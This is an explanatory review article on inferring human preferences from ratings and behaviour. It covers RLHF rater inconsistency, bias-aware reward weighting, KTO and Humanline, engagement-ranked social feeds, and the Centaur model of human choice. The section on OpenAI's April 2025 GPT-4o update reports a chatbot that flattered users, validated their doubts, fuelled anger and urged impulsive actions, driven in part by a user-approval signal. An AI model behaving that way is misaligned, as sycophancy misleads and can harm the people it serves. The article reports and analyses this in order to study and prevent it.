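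They applied some of these checks to two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, which contain ratings on a 100-point scale. They counted two ratings as inconsistent if the same person had scored near-identical items at least 15 points apart. Of the 683 pairs in PRISM, 20 per cent were inconsistent, as were 36 per cent of the 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

In PRISM, 44 of these cases involved exactly the same prompt and answer. One rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They attributed four to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled opinion.

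The 25 non-attitudes are 57 per cent of the cases selected for inconsistency, so this figure can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The researchers also report that all inconsistent ratings of trivial content were non-attitudes, but this follows largely from their definition, which relies on whether the content gives people anything to have an opinion about.

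The PluriHarms test used seven pairs of similar requests that people had rated for harmfulness. Among the pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, 17 per cent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a version worded in different technical language. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a constructed preference, though the rater may not have understood the second version.

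The less consistent half of raters were also more lenient, rating content 13.2 points less harmful on average than the other half. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. A developer therefore can't assume that inconsistent raters' errors cancel out.

The filtered verdicts aren't necessarily better. Someone who rates everything at 100 is perfectly consistent, and such raters could account for part of the link between consistency and severity. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

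One defence of standard practice is that statisticians already have tools for unreliable raters, such as giving each rater a separate β. A rater who picks A three times out of four arguably has a weak preference for A, which is worth learning. Ghafouri and colleagues agree when the rater is weighing real considerations. But a rater who follows the order or wording of the answers could also pick A three times out of four, and β doesn't distinguish between the two raters.

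The researchers say the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, which suggests that carelessness doesn't fully explain them. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation, so developers couldn't easily screen for consistency in advance. They could instead repeat a small share of the questions, which would cost much less than checking every judgement.

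### Raters under strain

Working conditions might also change a rater's judgement. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that raters who spend long periods on distressing material may come to favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. They present no data from raters to test this hypothesis. Their evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, who often work under similar contracts, sometimes for the same companies.

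A shift in judgements caused by strain could survive averaging. If a fraction f of judgements comes from people under strain, and strain changes the probability of preferring an answer by δ, the overall probability changes by f × δ. With f at 0.2 and δ at 0.15, an answer that would have won half its comparisons wins 53 per cent. The reward model then gives it a lead of 0.12, and with τ at 0.1, training multiplies its odds by 3.3. Hiring more raters doesn't help if the new ones work under the same conditions. Testing the reward model on further judgements from the same workforce won't reveal the shift either, because those judgements also contain it.

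Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for signs of this by giving a language model 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma and grief, loneliness, neutral questions, and cases on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. The audit measures features such as how soon an answer validates the user's feelings and the ratio of validation to practical advice. They argue that general training for warmth should raise these measures on all prompts, while the influence of strained raters should raise them mostly on the distressing ones.

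As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge, that pattern would still be weak evidence about raters, because a company might deliberately make its chatbot gentler with people in distress. A direct test would follow individual raters over time to see whether their choices change with exposure, but only the companies have the records this requires.

The planned pilot compares successive versions of Tulu 3, an open language model whose preference data included judgements by OpenAI's GPT-4o. If GPT-4o's own training had led it to favour effusive support, its judgements could have passed that preference on to a model that raters under strain had never judged.

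### The update that users liked

GPT-4o is also the best-known example of a chatbot that became too agreeable. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the version in ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

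Adding a useful signal can make a flattering answer score higher than a candid one. Suppose the main signal scores the candid answer one point higher, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings have a weight of 0.2, the candid answer leads by 0.5 points. If both have a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer leads by 0.25 points.

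Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy. The company went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night to limit the damage, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

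An earlier notice, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A user who is about to send a furious email to his boss may give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that calls the email brave, then wish the next morning that it had told him to wait. His preference, in the sense used here, is closer to what he thinks the next morning than to what he liked at the time. OpenAI conceded that a single default personality couldn't suit all of the 500 million people using ChatGPT each week.

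The episode is stronger evidence that users' approval can fail to reveal a problem than that the thumbs signal caused it. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI published no comparison of the update with and without the thumbs signal. It later added tests for sycophancy and promised that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a release even when users' ratings looked good.

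### Giving suspect judgements less weight

In OpenAI's case, the experts' doubts lost out to users' approval. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give doubt a formal place in the training of the reward model. They assign each judgement its own β, according to how likely it is that a cognitive bias produced it:

$$\beta = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D)\big)$$

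A language model acting as a judge estimates D, the probability that bias influenced the choice. θ sets how high D must be to reduce the judgement's weight, β, substantially, and k sets how sharply the weight falls. With k at 10 and θ at 0.5, a judgement with a D of 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with a D of 0.9 gets 0.02.

One of their examples is a problem by Tversky and Kahneman. People read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

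Suppose three raters choose the wrong answer and one chooses the right one. If β is 1 for everyone, the wrong answer leads by 1.1 points. A different fixed β would change the size of that lead but not which answer is ahead. If β is instead 0.02 for the three suspect judgements and 0.98 for the other, the right answer leads by about 3.6 points. D depends on the response a rater chose as well as the question, so a rater who avoids the trap keeps their full weight.

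Horter and colleagues tested the method on CogBias, a large set of questions designed to elicit 29 kinds of bias. They simulated raters who usually chose the biased answer. The table shows how often the trained language model gave the unbiased answer.

| Biased choices for each unbiased one | β fixed at 1 | β set for each judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

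Before this training, the language model gave the unbiased answer 42.4 per cent of the time. Other fixed values of β did no better than β = 1 in the three-to-one test. The new method made no significant difference on a separate test of truthfulness.

The results depend on how well the judge recognises each bias. For 21 kinds of bias, the judge identified the more biased answer over 85 per cent of the time, and accuracy was more than 80 percentage points higher than with the fixed β. For four kinds, the judge did little better than guessing, and accuracy rose by at most one percentage point. Horter and colleagues also used information that a developer might not have. They used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge was systematically wrong and reverse its verdicts, and they chose k and θ to separate the biased answers from the correct ones.

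No human raters took part, and the questions had answers that the researchers could treat as correct. Many of the judgements that shape a chatbot have no such answer. If the judge treats choosing comforting words over practical advice as a bias, the reward model will largely ignore people who really want comfort. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that the judge's idea of a bias is a normative assumption that the raters' choices can't confirm. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism but say they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological research has found people choose less rationally.

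### Prospect theory in the training objective

Ethayarajh and colleagues took a different approach to human irrationality in 2024. They argued that a language model should maximise the value people get from its answers, and took the shape of that value from prospect theory, with its reference point and diminishing sensitivity. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization or KTO, needs only a record of whether a person liked each answer. It has no separate reward model. The reward is the logarithm of how much more probable an answer has become since training began:

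$$r = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

$$v = \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\kappa(r - z_0)\big)\ \text{if liked}, \qquad v = \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\kappa(z_0 - r)\big)\ \text{if disliked}$$

Training maximises the average of v. The reference point z₀ measures how far the whole model has moved from its starting point, so a crude change that affects every answer brings little gain. λ_D and λ_U are the weights on liked and disliked answers, and κ sets how quickly the value levels off. With κ and λ_D at 1 and z₀ at 0, a liked answer starts with a value of 0.5. Doubling its probability raises the value to 0.67, and making it ten times as probable raises it to 0.91. Going from ten to a hundred times adds only 0.08.

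KTO's main competitor was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, even when each pair was split into two separate ratings for KTO. In one test, it did so after the researchers discarded 90 per cent of the liked answers. The next table gives one 7-billion-parameter model's scores out of 100 on school mathematics problems and a set of hard reasoning tasks.

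| Training method | Mathematics | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO, equal weights | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, liked answers count half as much | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO, liked answers count double | 43.1 | 45.3 |
| KTO without a reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO without diminishing sensitivity | 42.0 | 6.1 |

The reference point and diminishing sensitivity both helped, but loss aversion, probably the best-known part of prospect theory, did not. The standard version of KTO gives liked and disliked answers equal weight, and the setting closest to human loss aversion, in which disliked answers count double, did much worse on both tests. When the numbers of liked and disliked answers differ, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the liked ones between 1 and 1.5 times as much total weight as the disliked ones. They suggest weighting disliked answers more heavily may suit tasks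 such as preventing toxic language, where avoiding bad answers matters more than producing excellent ones.

The KTO paper also offers a statistical explanation for the method's success. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so an answer that someone liked but the model has come to find very improbable hardly affects training. That is useful if the person pressed the wrong button, but harmful if the answer contains something difficult that the model still has to learn. *MR-Align* (2025) adapts KTO to improve factual accuracy in models that reason step by step.

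KTO left out probability weighting because people never see a language model's probabilities. In *Humanline*, Liu and colleagues restored it. They assume that people overestimate how often a model produces extreme outputs and underestimate how often it produces typical ones. They argue that training should use examples in those perceived proportions.

In practice they change an existing training method in two ways. Every few steps, they replace the reference model with a recent version of the model in training. They also limit how much any token (a word or part of a word) can count. If a token has become more than about 4.5 times as probable as it is under the reference model, or less than about 0.22 times, they set the ratio to that limit. They prove that a similar limit in standard methods, which engineers introduced to keep training stable, is a special case of sampling according to distorted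 probabilities.

The main benefit is faster training. Training usually works better when the model keeps generating fresh answers for scoring, but this is slow. On a test of following instructions, models trained this way beat a stronger model 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as models trained on a fixed set of answers. With the changes, models trained on the fixed set did as well as those trained on fresh answers, and with one method, training ran more than six times faster. In mathematics, a model that generated new answers only every 64 steps solved 59.3 per cent of problems, the same as one that generated them at every step. Liu and colleagues caution that the fixed answers must be good enough, and that nobody has shown that people distort a language model's probabilities as they distort those of a gamble.

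### Correcting a distortion or copying it

A developer can use a model of human bias to interpret people's choices or to define what training should maximise, and the two uses can have opposite effects. If raters give long answers an extra half point, subtracting it recovers their view of quality, while including it in the training objective rewards the language model for writing long answers. Horter and colleagues try to remove the influence of bias, whereas KTO and Humanline put distortions into the objective.

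The case for training models on value as people experience it is that this may be what they care about. Someone can reasonably mind one dangerous tip about cleaning a carpet more than she enjoys one excellent tip, and an assistant that treats the two as equal would serve her badly. Comparisons also leave out information that matters to her, since they record which answer she preferred but not whether both were good or both were bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a version of this point, and suggest that it may explain why KTO's advantage over DPO was larger with human evaluators than with an automated judge.

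But those evaluators gave the same kind of immediate approval that misled OpenAI. The case is weakest for probability weighting, because Oprea's experiments suggest that people distort probabilities when they struggle with the arithmetic. A loss function that copied this distortion would reproduce a bias rather than serve a preference, since few people would want an assistant to preserve their arithmetic mistakes.

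It is also unclear how much of these methods' success comes from modelling human psychology. KTO works best on these tests without loss aversion. Most of Humanline's improvement came from updating the reference model, not from the limit that represents probability weighting. Humanline also helped with mathematics, where a program can check the answer without relying on human perception. Liu and colleagues reply that mathematical reasoning still uses human language. A simpler explanation is that both methods keep extreme examples from dominating training, which would help whether or not people have the distortions they model.

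If so, the feedback probably matters more than the shape of the loss. KTO can learn from the kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data that OpenAI added to GPT-4o's training. If users reward flattery, KTO will make flattery more probable at any setting of λ. A developer could collect a second rating from the same users a week later, when the man with the furious email knows how his boss reacted.

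## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

A social network gathers evidence about its users whenever they scroll, whereas chatbot developers have to ask people to compare answers. The network's ranking program learns mainly from what people do, and it chooses what each person sees next without a human checking the choice. Twitter's program predicted ten kinds of engagement with each post, such as replying, reposting or lingering for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

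Ranking by engagement relies on a simple human model, in which people engage with what they want to see. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform that uses this model to a party host who refills an empty bowl of crisps. The guest who emptied the bowl may love crisps, or may be hoping that somebody will move them out of reach. The paper assumes that the platform only wants to make its users happy, so any harm in the analysis comes from the human model, not from pursuing advertising revenue.

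### One more post

Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as two selves, one impulsive and one reflective. After each post, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, and if it does, the user keeps scrolling regardless of what the reflective self wants. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. They call p the "moreishness" of the content, and treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones.

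The reflective self gets an average value of v̄ from each post and gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each post, her interest survives with probability q, so it lasts for 1/(1 − q) posts on average. Later posts are worth nothing to her, but she can't leave until the impulsive self loses interest too, which takes another p/(1 − p) posts on average. Her expected welfare S and session length T are therefore

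$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the expected welfare is negative, she doesn't open the app. She foresees her own weakness, like the diner who took a detour to avoid the donut shop.

Suppose each post is worth 2, her time is worth 1 per post, and q is 0.8. Then she would like to read five posts.

| Moreishness (p) | Average session, in posts | Welfare |
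|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

As the platform makes its posts more moreish, sessions grow from five posts to nine, while the user's welfare falls from 5 to 1. When moreishness reaches 0.9, a visit would leave her worse off by 4, so she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

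The platform could also have reached an average session of nine posts by holding her real interest for longer, with p at 0 and q at 0.89. Her welfare would then be 9. A platform that measures only the average session can't distinguish this improvement from the change that left her welfare at 1.

### When engagement is a safe guide

If the impulsive self plays no part and the value of each post stays the same, longer sessions mean happier users. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad, which a host can safely refill. But even without an impulsive self, longer sessions can leave users worse off. If the platform switches to posts that are worth 1.3 each and hold a user's interest for ten posts, her session doubles but her welfare falls from 5 to 3.

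Often the same change makes posts both harder to stop reading and more enjoyable. Suppose every 0.1 added to p also adds 0.08 to the value of a post. Her welfare then rises from 5 to a peak of 6 when p is 0.5. It falls after that, but sessions keep lengthening until p is about 0.9, when she reads nearly 14 posts and gains nothing overall. Engagement and welfare rise together only until p reaches 0.5, so the platform needs other evidence to decide when to stop raising p.

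The model is theoretical and leaves out addiction in the fuller sense, where past use changes what a person wants later. Like the model of the tempted diner, it also assumes which of a person's conflicting wishes is her preference.

### An audit of Twitter

In a 2025 study in PNAS Nexus, Milli and colleagues tested the effects of engagement ranking on Twitter. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American adults through a crowd-working site. All said they used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the top ten posts from each person's engagement feed while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten latest posts from the accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the posts, mixed in random order. Some took part up to four times, so the study covers 1,730 pairs of feeds.

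The chronological feed serves as a baseline because somebody who follows angry people will see angry posts under any ranking. Differences between the two feeds show what engagement ranking adds to the effect of whom a person follows. The table gives these differences in standard deviations of participants' averages in the chronological feed. An effect of 0.47 would move a typical participant from the 50th percentile to roughly the 68th.

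| Effect of the engagement feed | All posts | Political posts only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Author's hostility to the other political side | +0.24 | not separate |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 | not separate |
| Reader wants to see posts like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

For the last row, participants answered "yes", "indifferent" or "no" when asked whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like the one in front of them. They slightly preferred the engagement feed overall, but they liked its political posts less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement feed. For politics, the ranking appears to increase that time by showing posts that people say they don't want, as the two-selves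 model predicts. It did no obvious harm by this measure for other posts.

The audit doesn't test the two-selves model directly, because the researchers never observed which of these posts people would have lingered on. The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats (56 per cent, against 43 per cent in the survey). Readers might have misjudged an author's anger, but the results were broadly the same when GPT-4 labelled the posts.

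### Ranking by what users say

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third feed for each person, containing the ten posts that person had most wanted out of about twenty. It contained less anger and less partisan hostility than the engagement feed, but almost all the reduction came from removing posts by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed.

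A reader may well prefer such a feed after careful thought. In that case the feed doesn't diverge from her preference, but it could still leave her more partisan or make public life worse for everyone else. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate. Many posts tied in their ranking because the survey allowed only three answers. They found that breaking ties in favour of posts without hostility greatly reduced attacks on the other side without adding more posts from the reader's own. A platform could do better still, since it has far more than twenty posts to choose from, but it would have to predict most people's answers because few users fill in surveys.

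What people click on can differ greatly from what they say they want. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged news feeds for themselves, and their feeds were less similar to the engagement-maximising feed than random feeds were.

### Judging a visit by the next one

Behaviour may still reveal the reflective preference if the platform looks beyond the session. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose using the times at which people come back. They assume that a moreish visit creates a strong urge to return that soon fades, while a useful visit creates a weaker pull that lasts. In slightly different notation, the rate at which a user opens the app at time t is

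$$h(t) = \mu + \sum_{s<t}\left(a_s\,\delta_1 e^{-\delta_1 (t-s)} + b_s\,\delta_2 e^{-\delta_2 (t-s)}\right)$$

Here μ is her background rate, and the sum runs over her past visits. A visit at time s triggers a_s extra visits through impulse and b_s through usefulness. The impulse effect fades at rate δ₁, and the usefulness effect fades more slowly, at rate δ₂.

Suppose the rates are 4 and 1 per day. An evening of gossip has an a of 0.4 and a b of 0.1, and an evening of useful advice has an a of 0.1 and a b of 0.4. Each leads to half an extra visit on average, so a platform that only counted return visits would rate them equally. But the timing of those visits differs. Immediately afterwards, gossip raises the rate by 1.7 visits a day and advice raises it by 0.8. A day later, the increases are 0.07 and 0.15, and after two days the increase from advice is nearly four times the increase from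 gossip.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, given enough visits, the standard statistical method recovers both pulls and the kinds of post that produce them. The proof requires that the two fading rates differ, that the posts vary enough, and that what a user sees doesn't depend on when she visited before. The last condition is hard to meet for a feed that learns from every visit. Their evidence comes from a simulated user choosing among 1,000 items. The method recovered her tastes, and ranking by the estimated usefulness served her much better than ranking by engagement. But the simulation generated her visits from the same model that the method assumes, so it can't show whether real people return in this way.

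The theorem separates a fast pull from a slow one, and the researchers then assume that the slow one measures what the user values. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a normative assumption, and it can be wrong in either direction. Someone who has opened the same app out of habit for ten years looks satisfied, and Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addiction. The assumption also fails when a user finds a flat through a housing group and never needs it again, because leaving looks like disappointment.

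Another approach tries to learn more from each click by considering what the user passed over. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to reconstruct the options on a page, propose beliefs that would explain the choice, and combine those beliefs into a profile of the person. Profiles built from Amazon shopping records predicted people's attitudes and behaviour at least as well as profiles based on interviews and surveys. However, people shop more deliberately than they scroll, so the result may not carry over to feeds.

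### The feed also changes the user

All these methods treat the user's preferences as fixed, but an experiment on X (formerly Twitter) suggests that ranking can alter the evidence used to infer them. Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023, and published the results in *Nature* in February 2026. According to The News Minute's *A few weeks of X's algorithm can make you more right-wing*, people who switched to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans favour. La Nación's *Algoritmo de X (antes Twitter) promueve contenido conservador* adds that they were less likely to reduce their use of X, and that people who switched to the chronological feed showed no comparable change in attitudes.

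The researchers explain this asymmetry by proposing that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that many kept following them after returning to the chronological feed. A chronological feed treats a follow as a deliberate choice, but here the ranking had helped to produce it. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the same influence could have affected the baseline in the 2023 audit. If so, the audit may understate the effect of engagement ranking over several years.

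The experiment found no significant effect on people's dislike of the other party's supporters. A 2025 experiment, which The News Minute also describes, did find an effect when researchers re-ranked X feeds to reduce posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes. Feelings towards political opponents shifted by more than two points on a 100-point scale. The re-ranking targeted those posts specifically, whereas switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once.

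Another study, of 715 American users of X, found that the algorithm tended to amplify posts that clashed with the values people reported in a questionnaire. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports that one of the researchers, Ziv Epstein, pointed to replies, which make up under 7 per cent of interactions but count for much more than likes in the ranking. A reply is ambiguous evidence of what a user wants. If a user sees equal numbers of posts she enjoys and posts that infuriate her, and replies to 2 per cent of the first kind and 6 per cent of the second, three quarters of her replies are to posts that infuriate her, and a program that treats replies as requests for more will keep showing her such posts.

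In August 2026, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, responded that this was no longer true. He said X had recently given predicted replies 15 times as much weight when the post came from a friend, which had greatly reduced ragebait. The change makes sense as a correction to X's model of its users, because a reply to a friend is more likely to be part of a conversation. Engadget's reporter had seen no improvement in their own feed, but one person's feed and a former executive's post are not enough evidence to tell whether ragebait has fallen across X.

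Governments may take the blunter approach of making chronological feeds the default. In September 2026, Hutchinson reported that Australia's government was moving to do this (*Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, 2026). Clementson argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (2026) that people learn from ranking which messages spread, and change what they post as a result. Australia's change would test this in a way that experiments on a few thousand people can't, because those experiments change only the participants' feeds and everybody else posts as before.

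Support for the change varies with how much people use social media. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46 per cent of Americans favoured chronological feeds and 26 per cent algorithmic ones, but among the heaviest users 44 per cent favoured algorithmic feeds and 38 per cent chronological ones. Those users may get the most from the algorithm, or they may find it hardest to stop scrolling even when they want to.

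### Saying one thing and watching another

Poll answers and survey ratings have biases of their own. People may ask for the serious journalism they would like to be seen reading, or for what they think the researcher approves of. Their answers also depend on how the question is worded. Someone can be glad to have read one report of an earthquake and still answer "no" when asked if she wants more posts like it.

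Asking people about their preferences in more detail doesn't necessarily improve their feeds. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes interviews that drew out preferences people hadn't mentioned when they wrote their own instructions for a feed. Participants approved the longer lists but didn't prefer the resulting feeds. The researchers attribute this partly to the lists not showing which preferences mattered most, and they have added a step in which users rank them. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) instead uses a questionnaire about people's basic values to set the weights in the ranking. This avoids asking about individual posts but assumes that people can describe their values accurately.

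Another approach is to accept that answers are biased and model the bias. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) gives each film two qualities for each viewer, enrichment (its real value to her) and temptation (its immediate appeal). Both affect what she watches and how she rates it, but enrichment counts for more in ratings, because people usually think harder about a rating than about what to watch next.

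Suppose enrichment has a weight of 0.3 when she chooses and 0.8 when she rates, and temptation has the remaining weight.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Score when choosing | Score when rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long epic | 9 | 1 | 3.4 | 7.4 |
| Good comedy | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Scrolling on her phone | 1 | 7 | 5.2 | 2.2 |

If the service follows her ratings and offers only the epic, she picks up her phone and gets an enrichment of 1. If it offers only the comedy, she watches it and gets 6. Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to recommend whatever yields the most enrichment on average, given what she will actually choose, including things outside the service. In practice, the service has to estimate how enriching and tempting everything is. In tests on simulated data and on MovieLens, a collection of real film ratings, their method did better than recommenders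 that ignored temptation, including one that recommended the most enriching films.

The assumption that ratings reflect enrichment more than choices do is plausible, but the ratings can't confirm it. The model also has no term for vanity, so if a viewer gives the epic a high rating to seem cultured, the program will record the extra points as enrichment. Anwar and colleagues intend the model for services such as YouTube and Netflix, where people pick from a menu. They say it suits social feeds less well because users are almost certain to see a recommended post.

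One of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as their first DVD from Netflix and returned it four months later, unwatched. They eventually watched it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do, so they apparently did want to see the film and hadn't ordered it only for the sake of self-image. At home, they preferred the other things on offer.

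## Centaur and other models trained to predict human choices

The recommender that allows for temptation tests for a weakness that its designers chose in advance. An engineer could instead train a neural network on the choices that psychologists have recorded in decades of experiments. The network could learn the regularities in those choices, perhaps including biases that nobody has named.

### Thirteen thousand gambles

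Researchers tried this first with risky choice, where prospect theory and its rivals set a high standard. In 2021, a study in *Science* by Joshua Peterson and colleagues used 13,006 problems, each a choice between two gambles. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025), which reused the data, reports that at least 15 people answered each problem, five times each. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) recounts that the study's neural network captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. The network also recovered prospect theory's S-shaped value curve without having the theory built in.

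It also found that the value people put on a gamble depends on the alternative. In prospect theory, a gamble has the same value whatever else is on offer. Suppose someone can choose between a 5 per cent chance of $200 and a certain $10. With an α of 0.88, a γ of 0.7 and a β of 0.3, prospect theory and the softmax rule predict that she will take the gamble 77 per cent of the time. If the alternative is instead a 5 per cent chance of $150, they predict that she will choose the $200 gamble only 68 per cent of the time, although hardly anyone would choose the smaller prize at the same odds. The low probability shrinks the difference in value between the two gambles, and the softmax rule gives less certain predictions when the difference is small. Raising β would correct this prediction, but the model would then predict that she almost always turns down the certain $10. A theory in which the value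 of each gamble depends on the other can account for people ignoring the odds when they are equal.

### Ten million choices as text

In 2025, Binz, Akata and colleagues extended the approach to any experiment that can be described in words (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*). They built a dataset called Psych-101 from 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. The tasks included choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts, remembering letters and predicting the weather from tarot cards. For each session, the researchers wrote out the instructions, what the participant saw, which key the participant pressed and what happened next.

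The researchers then trained a language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, to predict the key presses. They called the result Centaur. They left Llama's own parameters unchanged and added small adapters to its layers. In slightly different notation from their preprint, *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), an adapted layer computes

$$Y = XW + s\,X L_1 L_2$$

where X is the layer's input, W is Llama's original matrix of parameters, and s sets the strength of the adapter. Training changes only L₁ and L₂, which are long, thin matrices. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains 67 million numbers, while L₁ and L₂ together contain about 131,000. The adapters added 0.15 per cent to Llama's size, and training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

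Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. The score is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Lower is better, and guessing between two options scores 0.69. The table also shows three tests on experiments that were not in Psych-101.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Standard cognitive model |
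|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur's score of 0.44 is equivalent to giving every choice people actually made a probability of 64 per cent. The equivalent for the standard models is 57 per cent. The average gap was 0.13 per choice, so after 100 choices the evidence would favour Centaur by a factor of about 440,000. Centaur beat the standard model in all but one of the experiments that had a standard model to compare it with.

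The comparison probably overstates Centaur's advantage. Binz and colleagues fitted each standard model with one set of parameters for all participants, whereas Centaur's input includes the person's earlier choices in the session, which may reveal individual habits. With three slot machines, the standard model scored 0.98, little better than the 1.10 expected from guessing. Its parameters came from a game with two machines, so this result mainly shows how badly those parameters transferred.

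Centaur can also simulate a participant, with its own choices fed back to it. In one slot-machine game it averaged 54.1 points, and people averaged 52.8. The researchers also tested it on a task from a study of economic games, which was to predict either people's moves or those of an artificial agent. Centaur predicted people's moves correctly 64 per cent of the time and the agent's only 35 per cent, much like the human participants in the original study.

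### Prediction without a theory

Several cognitive scientists doubt that these models explain how people think. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur leads towards a model of behaviour without cognition. A serious theory of memory rules out some results, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes. Centaur could learn to predict such results just as well if they were in its training data, so its accuracy doesn't explain why people forget. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that a system that thinks and one that doesn't could give identical answers, and a test that compares only answers couldn't distinguish them.

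Orr and colleagues also object that Centaur has about 7,000 parameters for every choice in its data. That figure includes all of Llama's parameters, while the adapters have about ten per choice, and testing on new participants guards against simple memorisation. Their objection about the experiments is harder to answer. Many participants saw pictures or had to respond under time pressure, but Centaur gets a written description, and nobody has tested whether people given that description respond the same way.

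Binz and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They made a weaker claim in the *Nature* paper than in the preprint, and described turning Centaur into a theory as the next step. They also gave an example of how Centaur could help with this. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts recommended each. The experts were 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent reliable. The language model DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people choose the product with more recommendations and break ties by following the best expert.

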